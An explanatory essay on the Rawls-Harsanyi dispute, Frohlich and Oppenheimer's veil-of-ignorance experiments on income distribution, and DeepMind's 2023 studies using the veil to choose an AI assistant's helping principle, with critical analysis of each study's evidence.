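# Frohlich and Oppenheimer's veil-of-ignorance experiments and their use as a precedent for choosing AI principles

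## What Rawls and Harsanyi predicted people would choose without knowing their place

The veil of ignorance is a thought experiment in which people choose the rules of their society without knowing which position they will hold in it. Anyone might turn out to be poor, ill or untalented, so even a selfish person has a reason to treat every position fairly. The economist John Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls both built moral theories on this idea, but Harsanyi expected people to choose the highest average welfare, while Rawls expected them to protect whoever ended up worst off. In the 1980s the social scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer began testing the question on real groups in a laboratory, and most of the groups chose a rule that neither man had predicted. In 2023 researchers at the AI company DeepMind used the method to ask which principle an AI assistant should follow.

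### The original position

The household rule that one person cuts the cake and the other chooses a slice works in much the same way. Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992), in *Choosing Justice*, the book that gathers their experiments, use it to show how self-interest can produce a fair result. The cutter divides the cake evenly because the other person will take any larger slice. The rule fails for something many people produce together, such as a society's income, because the amount to be shared then depends on how hard each of them works.

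In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1971) proposed a more general device, the original position. In it "no one knows his place in society", his class, his intelligence or strength, or even what he will value in life. The parties know the general facts of economics and psychology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains that they choose from a list of conceptions of justice drawn from the history of philosophy. They talk until all agree. Rawls meant this as a way to work out what people's existing convictions about fairness commit them to. He did not think that such a meeting had ever happened, or that an imaginary agreement could bind anyone.

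Rawls argued that the parties would adopt two principles. The first guarantees everyone the same basic liberties. The second requires fair equality of opportunity and includes the difference principle, under which inequalities of income, wealth and power must benefit the worst-off members of society as much as possible. Frohlich and Oppenheimer's experiments concerned only income, so they bear on the difference principle but not on the rest of Rawls's theory.

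### Harsanyi's argument from equal chances

Harsanyi had described a choice of this kind almost twenty years earlier. Harsanyi (1953), in *Cardinal Utility in Welfare Economics and in the Theory of Risk-taking*, imagined a chooser who knew how incomes would be spread across a society but not which income would be his. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, Harsanyi (1955) supposed that the chooser might become any member of the society, with that person's tastes as well as income.

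Harsanyi stated his view most clearly later, in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), a review of Rawls's book. A man who knows that he would be a wealthy capitalist under capitalism, and at best a minor official under socialism, will probably prefer capitalism, but that is only a personal preference. He makes a moral judgement if he chooses as though he had an equal chance of ending up in any position, from the best to the worst, in whichever society he chose.

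The mathematics is short. Suppose the society has *n* members, and let U₁, U₂ and so on up to Uₙ stand for the utility of each place, meaning how much life in that place is worth to the person living it. The chooser has a chance of 1/*n* of getting each one. His expected utility, which is each utility multiplied by its chance and then added up, is

(1/*n*)U₁ + (1/*n*)U₂ + … + (1/*n*)Uₙ = (U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ)/*n*

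The right-hand side is the society's average utility. A chooser who maximises his expected utility will therefore always prefer the society with the higher average, even without benevolence. Harsanyi took the rule of maximising expected utility from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who had derived it from a few conditions for consistent choice under risk.

Utility differs from income because an extra $1,000 usually matters more to a poor household than to a rich one. Mongin (2001) notes in *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics* that under this standard assumption, and if everyone's utility depends on income in the same way, Harsanyi's formula recommends equal incomes. Harsanyi's theory can therefore favour substantial redistribution. But Frohlich and Oppenheimer had to give their subjects something they could measure in dollars, so they presented Harsanyi's view as maximising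 average income.

### Rawls's caution and the quarrel over probability

Rawls's parties follow a rule called maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is best. When they apply it to whole societies, they compare only the poorest position in each, as if they were sure to end up there, and so they arrive at the difference principle.

Rawls defended this caution by arguing that the parties should not use probabilities when they have no evidence to base them on, though he accepted that someone in complete ignorance who insists on using them may reasonably make them equal. He also thought that the parties could more easily justify a cautious choice to other people, including their own descendants. Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, adds that the parties cannot predict how many people will end up rich or poor, which depends on the principle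 they adopt and on how later governments carry it out. The parties avoid this problem under maximin, because they need only compare the prospects of the worst-off.

Harsanyi thought maximin was absurd. In one of his examples, a New Yorker has two job offers, a dull and badly paid one at home and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight the next day. The worst outcome of staying is a poor job, and the worst outcome of going is death in a plane crash. Maximin therefore rules out Chicago, however safe the plane and however good the job, and by the same reasoning it would stop anyone from crossing a street. His medical example is directed against the difference principle. A doctor has enough antibiotic for only one of two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would gain a few months. The difference principle requires giving the drug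 to the cancer patient, who is worse off, but Harsanyi thought it was common sense to give it to the other patient.

The New York example shows that maximin is a bad rule for everyday life, but Rawls had defended it only for certain situations. Harsanyi conceded that maximin can give sensible answers in those situations, but replied that maximising expected utility gives nearly the same answers. The remaining question is whether the original position is one of those situations.

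Harsanyi argued that nobody can avoid using probabilities. Suppose someone is offered a choice between two free bets, one paying $100 if a certain candidate wins an election and the other paying $100 if the candidate loses. Choosing the first amounts to treating a win as at least 50% likely, and choosing the second amounts to treating it as at most 50% likely, even if the person never thinks of a number. By the same reasoning, a person who follows maximin acts as if the worst outcome were almost certain, and Harsanyi saw no justification for that. He also used the point about descendants against maximin, since everyone except the worst-off person could complain that an ancestor had given that one position too much weight.

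The bet shows that a consistent chooser acts on some probabilities, but not that those probabilities must be equal, which is what Harsanyi needed to show. Mongin separates two steps that Harsanyi combined: from being impartial to not knowing one's position, and from not knowing one's position to giving every position the same chance. The second step relies on a principle, associated with the mathematician Laplace, that people with no reason to favour any possibility should treat them all as equally likely. There are well-known objections to this principle. Harsanyi also defended equal chances as expressing the moral principle that everyone's interests should count the same. That is a reasonable belief, but it puts part of the moral conclusion into the premises, which makes the argument much less interesting. Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, accordingly treats the quarrel as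 one between different moral ideals, which no theorem about rational choice could settle.

Rawls and Harsanyi also disagreed about attitudes to risk. Frohlich and Oppenheimer describe Rawls as assuming a strong aversion to risk and Harsanyi as assuming none. Rawls objected that von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities mostly measure how people feel about gambling, which has no moral importance. Harsanyi answered that people's gambles show how much they want things: someone who pays $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of $1,000 must want the $1,000 very badly. So "no aversion to risk" fits Harsanyi only when the stakes are in units of utility, and a person can follow his theory and still be careful with money.

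Frohlich and Oppenheimer also cite a compromise between these extremes. In 1981, the economists Roger Howe and John Roemer modeled the choice behind the veil as a game. If the players are moderately averse to risk, they settle on a guaranteed minimum income and put no limit on incomes above it.

### Four principles and a worked example

Frohlich and Oppenheimer gave their subjects four principles to consider, though the groups were free to propose others.

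- **Maximising the floor income.** The best distribution is the one in which the poorest person has the highest income. This stands for Rawls's difference principle.
- **Maximising the average income.** The best distribution is the one with the highest average, which for a population of fixed size also means the highest total. This stands for Harsanyi's view.
- **Maximising the average with a floor constraint.** The group names a minimum income, discards every distribution in which anyone falls below it, and takes the highest average among the rest.
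- **Maximising the average with a range constraint.** The group names the largest gap it will accept between the richest and the poorest, discards every distribution with a wider gap, and takes the highest average among the rest.

Rawls had discussed and rejected both constrained principles. They are also incomplete until someone names a dollar figure, and a sample problem from the subjects' handbook shows how much that figure matters. The problem gives four possible distributions of yearly household income across five income classes. The averages below assume that the classes are of equal size.

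| Distribution | High | Medium high | Medium | Medium low | Low (the floor) | Average | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $32,000 | $27,000 | $24,000 | $13,000 | $12,000 | $21,600 | $20,000 |
| 2 | $28,000 | $22,000 | $20,000 | $17,000 | $13,000 | $20,000 | $15,000 |
| 3 | $31,000 | $24,000 | $21,000 | $16,000 | $14,000 | $21,200 | $17,000 |
| 4 | $21,000 | $20,000 | $19,000 | $16,000 | $15,000 | $18,200 | $6,000 |

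Someone who wants the highest floor would choose distribution 4, where the poorest class gets $15,000, while someone who wants the highest average would choose distribution 1. A floor constraint of $14,000 rules out distributions 1 and 2, and distribution 3 has the higher average of the remaining two. Lowering the constraint to $13,000 allows distribution 2 again, but distribution 3 still has the highest average of the three.

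At other figures, the floor constraint leads to the same choice as one of its rivals. Only distribution 4 meets a floor of $15,000, and it is also the choice of the difference principle. Every distribution meets a floor of $12,000, so the choice is again distribution 1, which has the highest average. Two people who both say they favour a floor constraint may therefore want very different societies. The choice under a range constraint also depends on the limit. A limit of $6,000 leads to distribution 4, one of $15,000 to distribution 2, one of $17,000 to distribution 3 and one of $20,000 to distribution 1.

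The handbook's solution used classes of unequal size, with half the population in the middle class, a quarter in the medium-low class, 10% each in the low and medium-high classes, and 5% at the top. With these weights, the averages are $20,750, $19,150, $19,850 and $18,050. Their order and every selection above stay the same.

The table also shows the appeal of a moderate floor. Moving from distribution 1 to distribution 3 raises the poorest class's income by $2,000 and lowers the average by only $400. Moving from distribution 3 to distribution 4 raises the poorest class's income by another $1,000, but the average drops by $3,000 and the class just above the bottom gains nothing.

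Moderate caution leads to the same choice. Suppose, for illustration, that each doubling of income adds the same amount of utility. If the classes are equal in size, Harsanyi's chooser would value the four distributions as much as guaranteed incomes of about $20,000, $19,400, $20,400 and $18,000, respectively, and would take distribution 3. A floor constraint of $14,000 and Harsanyi's actual theory can therefore lead to the same distribution in this problem, so a group that prefers the floor constraint to the highest average income has not necessarily rejected average utility.

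The philosopher Lara Buchak worked out another intermediate position. As Weithman explains it, her chooser starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by less than its probability. In one of her examples, the weight is the probability squared. In distribution 3 the chooser is sure of $14,000 and has an 80% chance of at least $2,000 more, so that $2,000 counts for 64% of its value. Adding the improvements for the higher classes in the same way gives distribution 3 a value of $17,840, compared with $17,280 for distribution 1, $17,200 for distribution 2 and $16,920 for distribution 4. Buchak's method still assumes an equal chance of being each person, so Weithman rejects it as an answer to Rawls's question about the basic institutions of a society.

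### Hare's complaint

A theorist can get almost any of these answers out of the original position by choosing a suitable attitude to risk. The British philosopher R. M. Hare made a similar complaint in a 1973 review of Rawls, which Frohlich and Oppenheimer quote. Hare wrote that Rawls had taken so much information away from his parties that it was hard to say what they would choose without filling the gap with Rawls's own intuitions. He said they reach their decisions "simply because they are replicas of Rawls himself", with the altruism removed and a veil over their heads.

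Frohlich and Oppenheimer thought that Harsanyi had the same problem. Like Rawls, he had to decide what preferences people behind the veil would keep and how they would trade one good against another. Rawls also let these people know the laws of economics and psychology, on which experts disagree. And Rawls and Harsanyi were each trying to work out alone what a varied group would conclude after an argument, which even a fair-minded person may not be able to do.

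Frohlich and Oppenheimer proposed to find out by asking real people. They acknowledged that no laboratory can strip subjects of their tastes and memories or put their life prospects at stake, and compared themselves to a physicist who has no perfect vacuum and tests a theory of motion in an imperfect one. But an experimenter can keep people from knowing which income they will draw, let them argue, and pay them according to the rule they agree on. Frohlich and Oppenheimer expected both Rawls and Harsanyi to be wrong. They guessed that people would care about the poor but also about incentives and what workers had earned, and would settle on one of the mixed principles.

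## What groups chose in the Frohlich and Oppenheimer experiments

Frohlich and Oppenheimer were right to expect a mixed principle to win. They and their Polish colleagues ran 98 sessions in Canada, the United States and Poland, and asked the group to choose a principle in 88 of them. Seven groups failed to agree. Among the other 81 groups, 63 chose a floor constraint, ten chose to maximise the average, seven chose a range constraint and one chose to maximise the floor. Whether the veil of ignorance produced this result is much less clear, because no group chose without it.

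### How a session worked

The experimenters recruited five students at a time from university classes, sat them at separate desks and gave each a booklet. The students read a short description of the four principles, ranked them, and marked how sure they were. They then worked through a sample problem and took a test. Anyone who failed took a second version, and everyone had to pass before going on.

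After ranking the principles again, each student made four choices alone, for money. Each time, the student picked a principle, which selected one of four income distributions, and then drew a slip from a bag that assigned an income class. Students received $1 for every $10,000 of income. The slip also listed what the student would have received under the other principles. In the first choice, a student who drew the lowest class got $1.30 after choosing to maximise the floor, $1.00 after choosing a floor constraint of $10,000, and 60 cents after choosing to maximise the average.

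The students ranked the principles a third time and then discussed which one should govern a larger payment to the whole group. They knew the experimenters had prepared a set of income distributions, but not how many or what they contained. They could add principles to the original four, but none that singled out a person by name. The discussion had to last at least five minutes, took about 25 on average, and ended only when everyone voted by secret ballot to stop. The group then compared the principles two at a time, again by secret ballot, and adopted one only if it won every comparison unanimously.

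If the group agreed on a principle, the experimenters picked a distribution that fitted it. If the group didn't agree, they picked one at random from the whole set. Either way, chance decided which income class each student got, so students who failed to agree lost only the assurance that the distribution would be one they thought fair. The session ended with a questionnaire and a final ranking.

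### Changing the stakes and the wording

The students could win only about $40. Frohlich and Oppenheimer could not raise the stakes to near a lifetime's income, so they varied how large the stakes seemed to see whether the choices changed. In one version they lowered the floors and raised the top incomes in the four practice problems. In another they gave each student a $40 credit and had the group choose a principle for distributing deductions from it. The final payments were the same as before, but students would now see them as the result of losses, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had found people react to more strongly than gains.

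Both changes should have drawn groups' attention to the worst outcome and made them more likely to choose the difference principle, but none of the 30 groups that faced one or both changes chose it. If anything, groups facing losses at ordinary stakes moved in the opposite direction. Five of 16 chose to maximise average income, compared with one of the 27 groups that reached agreement in the basic version.

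| Version | Floor constraint | Maximum average | Range constraint | Maximum floor | No agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 23 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| Losses | 11 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Higher variance | 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Higher variance and losses | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| No mention of justice | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Production (students worked for their income) | 15 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 63 | 10 | 7 | 1 | 7 |

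The version that did not mention justice was a response to critics who suspected that students were trying to please the experimenters. The introduction to the standard booklet was not neutral. Students first read that lifetime income depends partly on "genetic and social accidents" and that societies can deal with the resulting inequities by redistributing income. The revised booklet described only rules that committees use to divide money, and four of the six groups that used it still chose a floor constraint. Six groups are too few to show that the wording made no difference.

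### Agreement on a floor, disagreement on its height

The students came from the University of Manitoba, the University of Maryland, Florida State University and Warsaw University. At the time, Manitoba had a socialist provincial government, Ronald Reagan was president of the United States, and Poland was under communist rule. The floor constraint was the most common choice at all four sites. All seven groups that failed to agree were in Warsaw, where the experimenters had mistakenly told groups to vote after five minutes and gave them no second chance. Twelve other Warsaw groups agreed, as did all 64 North American groups that needed unanimity.

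Transcripts suggest why the floor constraint won. Most students did not want anyone to go hungry, but they also thought people should keep what they earn and have a reason to work. In one exchange, a student said that "a civilized society should be able to carry at least 10 percent" of its members, and another bargained the figure down to 2 percent. A floor constraint partly satisfied both of them. Students disliked the range constraint because it limited how much they could make.

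Howe and Roemer had predicted that moderately risk-averse people would make the same choice. But when Frohlich and Oppenheimer asked students what they would pay for a lottery ticket, they found no relationship between the students' answers and their support for an income floor.

Sixty-one of the groups that agreed on a floor constraint named a dollar figure for it, in yearly household income, and the figures ranged from $2,000 to $24,000.

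| Site | Groups | Mean floor | Median floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida State | 10 | $11,272 | $10,500 |
| Manitoba | 13 | $10,269 | $10,500 |
| Maryland | 29 | $10,983 | $11,850 |
| Warsaw | 9 | $19,733 | $21,600 |

Some of these floors may have been higher than any available distribution could meet. A group that set such a floor received the distribution with the highest floor, so some of the groups counted as evidence against Rawls may have received the distribution he would have recommended.

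Rawls had objected to mixed principles because he could not see how the parties would agree on where to set the constraint. Each group agreed on a floor, but the floors differed between groups. The best predictor of a group's floor was its members' general attitude to redistribution, which the questionnaire measured with four statements such as "Relative equality of wealth is a good thing." This attitude accounted for 44% of the variation in floors, and adding the site raised the figure to 57%. Frohlich and Oppenheimer regard the level of the floor as a matter for bargaining, and they think it reasonable that a rich society would set it higher than a poor one. But the floor determines how much the poor get, and the students' existing political views influenced it despite the veil.

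### Did the veil produce the choice?

Frohlich and Oppenheimer argue that the floor constraint has a claim to be a valid principle of justice because people agreed on it while reasoning impartially. They accept that the argument fails if the students already had this preference when they arrived, since the experiments would then be little more than an opinion poll.

In the first ranking, after reading only short descriptions of the principles, 57% of the students already put the floor constraint first. The share was the same just before the discussion and rose to 70% afterwards. Over the whole session, support for maximising the floor fell from 10% to 4%.

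Twenty-nine percent of students changed their first choice before the discussion, and 23% changed it between the start of the discussion and the end of the vote. Of the 93 who switched in the second period, 65 moved to the floor constraint and only 14 moved away from it. Students also became more confident in their rankings. Frohlich and Oppenheimer take this as evidence that the experiment changed people's views rather than just recording them.

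But the opinions members already held are nearly enough to explain the groups' choices. If each group had been five students drawn at random, with the preferences recorded just before the discussion, about 64% of the groups would have started with a majority for the floor constraint. In another 19%, it would have led or tied for first place without a majority. Groups that simply adopted their most popular option would have chosen the floor constraint about as often as the real groups did (78%). The secret ballots do not rule this out. Every member privately ranked the winning principle first in only 20 of the 76 unanimous groups, so most of these groups included someone who had compromised.

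Frohlich and Oppenheimer also compared these students with the members of ten groups on which they imposed a floor constraint without discussion. Of the 50 students in those groups, 25 ranked the floor constraint first before the announcement and 25 did so afterward. The comparison is good evidence that discussing and voting changed opinions, but it provides no evidence about the effect of the veil, because the students under the imposed rule did not know their future incomes either.

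No version of the experiment included groups whose members knew which incomes they would get when they chose a principle, so the effect of the veil itself was not tested. Such groups might have failed to agree, with the students assigned high incomes insisting on the highest average. Or they might have chosen a floor constraint anyway, because most students in these countries already believed in a safety net. In *X-Phi and Impartiality Thought Experiments*, Paulo and Pölzler (2020) criticize many later studies for the same reason: they tested the original position as a whole without isolating the veil. They add that most of these studies hid only people's incomes, not their sex, race or other characteristics. The studies also often asked subjects what they themselves preferred, while Rawls asked what rational representatives of free and equal citizens would choose.

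Frohlich and Oppenheimer offer some evidence that the students chose impartially. If ordinary self-interest had guided them, those with the best prospects in life should have resisted redistribution. But family background, expected salary and political party did little to predict which principle a student preferred, and background did not predict what the groups chose. Only 18 groups chose anything other than a floor constraint, however, so the group analysis could have detected only a strong effect. Frohlich and Oppenheimer also find it impressive that such a thin veil produced so much agreement, but the agreement would be no more surprising if the veil had had no effect.

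Frohlich and Oppenheimer acknowledged other weaknesses. Their participants were university students, who are young and mostly expect to do well. Each group had five people, who can trust one another in a way that a nation cannot. One group agreed to split its earnings equally for that reason, but said it would never do so in a larger society. The sessions lasted only an hour or two. A forceful speaker could also change the result. In one group, a student objected to maximising average income, saying, "I just hope to hell I don't find myself on the bottom", but another, who judged the matter as "some kind of god", persuaded the group to choose it.

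The practice problems may also have biased the choice. In them, the distribution with the highest average always had the lowest floor, or tied for it, which made maximising the average look riskier than it has to be. Frohlich and Oppenheimer reply that groups in the production experiments made similar choices without the practice problems.

### Working under the rule

People may accept a rule before they know their position and resent it once they see what it costs them. The philosopher Robert Nozick argued that people are entitled to what they earn, so any scheme for maintaining a pattern of incomes violates their rights. Frohlich and Oppenheimer predicted from this that support for the floor would fade when students saw their own wages taxed, and ran 28 production experiments to test it.

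Students in these sessions knew that they would have to work for their income, but not what the work would be. Thirteen groups chose a principle unanimously and five by majority vote. The experimenters imposed a floor constraint of $9,900 on the other ten, without discussion. All the students then spent three rounds correcting spelling mistakes in passages by the sociologist Talcott Parsons, whose prose Frohlich and Oppenheimer considered arduous even without the mistakes. The first four corrections in a round paid 25 cents each, the next four $1.50 each, and any after that $3 each. To apply the principle, the experimenters counted each dollar as $8,320 of yearly income. After every round they taxed income above the floor at a single rate and used the money to bring everyone else up to it.

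The students' overall support for the floor constraint barely changed. Of the 105 whose rankings Frohlich and Oppenheimer could track, 68 ranked it first before the work began and 66 at the end. Taxpayers remained about as satisfied as the people they supported. In a pilot session, one strong speller stopped working when he learned that another member had found no mistakes. He watched the other student struggle for a minute, realised that the problem was ability, not laziness, and went back to work.

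But the tax was often small. If two members of a group found three mistakes each and the other three found eight each, each of the better spellers would have given up about 29 cents out of $7.00 to support the imposed floor, which was worth about $1.19 a round. A 4% tax is a weak test of Nozick's prediction. Some groups set much higher floors, but the average in these sessions was only $10,750.

Students who received transfers raised their output from 3.66 corrections in the first round to 5.42 in the last when their group had chosen its rule. Recipients' output fell from 3.20 to 3.05 when the experimenters had imposed the rule. The difference in the final round was statistically significant. Taxpayers finished at almost the same level in both cases, with 8.32 and 8.17 corrections.

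Frohlich and Oppenheimer conclude that taking part in the decision gave recipients a reason to work harder. They consider whether discussion had merely made the groups friendlier, but argue that friendlier groups would have worked harder from the first round, when there was no significant difference. However, the groups that had a rule imposed on them had neither the discussion nor the choice, and Frohlich and Oppenheimer acknowledge that they cannot tell which of the two mattered. The comparison rests on only 38 recipients in the groups that chose and 21 in the others. Because groups set different floors, a middling speller could be a recipient in one group and a taxpayer in another.

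The evidence on satisfaction is weaker. Before the first round, students under an imposed rule rated their satisfaction with it at 3.33 out of 5, compared with 3.94 for students who had chosen theirs. After the third round the scores were 3.60 and 3.90, and the difference was no longer significant. Frohlich and Oppenheimer suggest that students came to like the imposed rule by living under it. But the earlier scores for the imposed rule came from 15 students and the last one from 42, so the rise may reflect the opinions of the 27 students added to the final score.

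### Later studies

Paulo and Pölzler cite four successful replications of the main result. Douglas Bond and Jong Chul Park published one in 1991, with subjects in Korea and the United States, and others followed in 2005 and 2013. The fourth, by Grzegorz Lissowski, Tadeusz Tyszka and Włodzimierz Okrasa, reports the Warsaw sessions that Frohlich and Oppenheimer had already counted, so it adds no independent support. Gaitán, Aguiar and Viciana (2024), surveying the field in *The Experimental Turn in Moral and Political Philosophy*, quote the economist James Konow's conclusion that empirical studies offer almost no support for the difference principle, although they show concern for the least advantaged.

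The case against the difference principle is therefore fairly strong, at least as a description of what people choose when only income is at stake. Support for the floor constraint may depend more on which other principles are offered. Bruner (2018), in *Decisions behind the veil*, added Rawls's principle of fair equality of opportunity to the choices and tested whether people give one principle absolute priority over another. Subjects widely supported both equal opportunity and utilitarianism, the view that the best arrangement produces the most welfare. When the two conflicted, they gave priority to utilitarianism. This result favours Harsanyi more than the original experiments did, where ten of 81 groups chose to maximise average income.

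## How DeepMind applied the veil of ignorance to an AI assistant in 2023

Frohlich and Oppenheimer never compared their groups with people who knew their position. Later researchers made that comparison in experiments where individuals chose alone. DeepMind's researchers did the same in 2023 and found that people who did not know their position were more likely than those who did to have an AI assistant help the worst-off. Their studies are better evidence of the veil's effect than the 1992 experiments, but weaker evidence of which principle people prefer, because participants had only two to choose from.

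### Choosing alone

Schildberg-Hörisch (2010), in *Is the veil of ignorance only a concept about risk?*, tested whether people behind the veil share because they are cautious or because they value equality. Participants divided 12 units of money between two roles, a dictator and a receiver. The receiver got only half a unit for each unit the dictator gave up, so an equal split left each with four. Some participants knew they were the dictator. Others chose behind the veil, before a random draw assigned their roles. In a third version, participants also chose before the draw, but there was no second person, and nobody received the money for the other role. Caution was the only reason to share in this version, so any extra sharing behind the veil suggested a concern for equality.

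Caution was expensive. A dictator who gives up *x* units keeps 12 − *x*, and the receiver gets *x*/2. Someone with an equal chance of each role can therefore expect

½(12 − *x*) + ½(*x*/2) = 6 − *x*/4

units on average. Giving up nothing produces the highest average, six units, while Rawls's maximin rule requires giving up eight units in return for a certain four. Participants chose more equal splits behind the veil than as dictators, but only a minority followed maximin. Many also shared more when there was a second person. A working-paper version with 167 participants, Hörisch (2008), reported this last difference among women but not among men.

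Other experiments found that the veil made people more utilitarian. In *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good* (2019), Huang, Greene and Bazerman had participants reason behind the veil first. These participants were more likely to choose the greater total benefit in a classic moral dilemma, a medical dilemma, a real donation to charity and a policy decision about self-driving cars. In *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Mitigates Self-Serving Bias* (2021), Huang, Bernhard and colleagues asked who should get a scarce ventilator. Older participants opposed favouring younger patients, but supported it when they had to choose without knowing their own age.

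In all these experiments the veil made it harder for people to favour themselves, but what they favoured instead depended on the decision. The effect is also unreliable. *Doing the right thing (or not) in a lemons-like situation* (2024) cites surveys of experiments that compared choices made before and after people learned their roles. Several experiments found a difference, while others found mixed effects or none. Where there was a difference, people tended to be more generous behind the veil.

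### Gabriel's proposal

Value alignment is the task of making an AI system act on appropriate human values or principles. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020), a researcher at DeepMind, argued that even someone who had found the correct moral theory could not persuade everybody else of it, so building it into a powerful technology would impose it on people who reasonably disagreed. He therefore looked for a fair way to choose principles. He considered building on values that different cultures already share, such as human rights, and combining people's views through voting or a similar procedure. He also considered asking which principles people would choose for AI if they knew neither their place in society nor their own moral beliefs.

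Gabriel expected people behind this veil to want AI to be safe and, less certainly, to allow opportunities for human control. He also thought they might oppose large gaps between those who gain from AI and those who lose. A strong version of this view would require AI to bring the greatest benefit to the world's worst-off people. He expected people to choose different principles for different kinds of AI, such as a personal assistant and a public service. The experiments that followed tested only how one assistant should distribute its help, and participants still knew their own moral beliefs.

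### The harvesting game

In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), including Gabriel, recruited 2,508 people in the United Kingdom through the online research platform Prolific. Each participant joined a group of four players who harvested trees in separate fields, some much denser than others. Participants expected a bonus that rose with the number of trees from their own field. The other three players were bots, although the researchers presented them as people in four of the five studies. An AI assistant collected extra trees and added them to some players' harvests.

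The researchers told participants that they had been picked at random to choose the assistant's principle, and that the other players would never find out who had decided. Under the prioritarian principle, the assistant would gather trees for whichever players were "most disadvantaged" when the round began. Under the maximisation principle, it would "collect as many trees as possible" by helping players in the denser fields. Participants in the control condition knew which field they had when they chose, while those behind the veil learned it afterwards. The researchers excluded 407 people who had misunderstood the principles and analysed the choices of the other 2,101.

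A selfish person in the control condition would choose maximisation in a dense field and the prioritarian principle in a sparse one. Behind the veil, someone with an equal chance of each field can expect more trees under maximisation, because the group as a whole gets more. Harsanyi made the same argument about utility. A person who chooses the prioritarian principle behind the veil gives up some of those expected trees, out of caution, concern for others or both.

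### What participants chose

The researchers reported the veil's effect as an odds ratio. If 75% of one group choose an option, the odds of choosing it are 75 to 25, or 3. If 25% of another group choose it, the odds are 25 to 75, or one-third. The odds ratio is 3 divided by one-third, or 9, even though the first percentage is only three times the second. A ratio of 1 would mean that the groups did not differ.

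| Study | Version | Recruited | Analysed | Odds ratio for the prioritarian choice | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic | 239 | 209 | 9.3 | 2.7 to 37.6 |
| 2 | Basic, with a larger sample | 890 | 776 | 2.6 | 1.5 to 4.5 |
| 3 | Real-time game | 891 | 707 | 2.2 | 1.2 to 4.0 |
| 4 | Participants knew the other players were bots | 253 | 213 | 4.5 | 1.4 to 16.8 |
| 5 | Principles labelled only A and B | 235 | 196 | No significant effect | |

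The ratio of 9.3 is the most striking but very imprecise. Studies 2 and 3 are better guides because they were larger and the researchers had registered their plans in advance. A ratio of 2.6 is still a substantial effect. If half the control group had chosen the prioritarian principle, it would mean that about 72% chose it behind the veil.

In studies 1 and 2, participants read about the harvest and saw the results in a bar chart. In study 3, they learned the principles from videos of the assistant at work, then steered a figure around a field for 60 seconds alongside bots that replayed earlier players' movements. The result was similar, so it does not depend on reading a description or a chart.

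Study 5 is harder to interpret. The researchers replaced the descriptions of the principles with the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B", and participants saw bar charts of what each principle would do. Weidinger and colleagues suggest that people need to see a principle in words before they reason morally about it. But the original descriptions were not neutral. One mentioned disadvantaged players, while the other did not mention that the help would go to players who already had the most trees. The veil may therefore have made people more responsive to a sympathetic description. With only 196 participants, study 5 could also have missed a moderate effect. Gabriel and McKee (2023) wrote in DeepMind's summary of the research, *How can we build human values into AI?*, that the pattern appeared in all five versions of the game, but it did not appear in study 5.

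### Keeping to a choice

Rawls hoped that people would reach reflective equilibrium, a settled fit between their principles and their considered judgements. The researchers tested something narrower, which they called reflective endorsement. After the harvest, they randomly assigned each participant a new field and asked which principle they would choose for another round. They focused on people who had benefited from their first choice but would lose by repeating it.

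In study 2, among people who chose the prioritarian principle in a sparse field and then received a dense one, 66% of those who had first chosen behind the veil repeated their choice, compared with 30% in the control condition. Among people who chose maximisation and then moved to a sparse field, only 29% of the veil group and 33% of the control group repeated it. The veil also made people more likely to repeat their choices in studies 1 and 3, but the effect was not significant in studies 4 and 5.

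The gap between 66% and 30% overstates how much the veil changed people's commitment. In the control condition, people in sparse fields had a selfish reason to choose the prioritarian principle, and many of them would drop it in a dense field. Suppose that 30% of people always want to help the worst-off and the other 70% want whatever benefits them. In the control condition, everyone in a sparse field chooses the prioritarian principle, and 30% repeat that choice after moving to a dense field. Behind the veil, the selfish people have to guess which principle will benefit them. If half of them choose the prioritarian principle, 65% of participants choose it at first, and 30 out of every 65, or 46%, repeat it. In this example, the veil produces a 16-point gap, almost half of the observed 36 points, without changing anyone's values.

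A wish to be consistent may explain some of the rest. Participants had just explained their first choice in writing when the researchers asked for the second. Switching would have been awkward for someone who had written about fairness, but consistent for someone who had written about earning more. The second choice was also hypothetical. Nobody played the extra round, so keeping the same principle didn't reduce anyone's earnings.

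### Fairness, risk and politics

Weidinger and colleagues argue that the veil works mainly by making people think about fairness. Two raters, who did not know which condition each participant had been in, marked whether each written explanation mentioned fairness or equality. People behind the veil mentioned them significantly more often in every study except the fourth.

In study 1, these explanations accounted for 51.2% of the variation in what people chose behind the veil. Attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5%, and two measures of political orientation for 2.5% and 1.0%.

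This comparison gives too much weight to fairness as an explanation. Participants gave their reasons after they had chosen and seen the results, and "fair" is an obvious way to describe helping the worst-off. A person who chose the prioritarian principle out of caution could easily have called it fair. One participant wrote that, not knowing which field to expect, "I figured I might as well make it more fair for everyone." That could be a moral reason, a form of insurance or both. The risk score came from a general questionnaire, which may be a poor guide to how someone would treat a bonus of £1.50.

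Study 4 also casts doubt on the fairness explanation. Participants knew that the other players were bots, so no other person could gain or lose, but the veil still made them more likely to choose the prioritarian principle. References to fairness still predicted their choices better than attitudes to risk did (29.8% against 8.9%). Caution or a habit of treating bots like people could explain this result. Schildberg-Hörisch's one-person version is a better test of motives because it compares what people did with their money rather than what they said about it afterwards.

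The finding on politics is more convincing, but it is narrower than it first appears. In the 1992 experiments, political attitudes only weakly predicted which principle a student preferred but strongly predicted how high a group set its income floor. DeepMind's participants did not set a floor, so they had no chance to disagree about how much help the worst-off should get.

### How the two designs compare

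| | 1992 experiments | 2023 studies |
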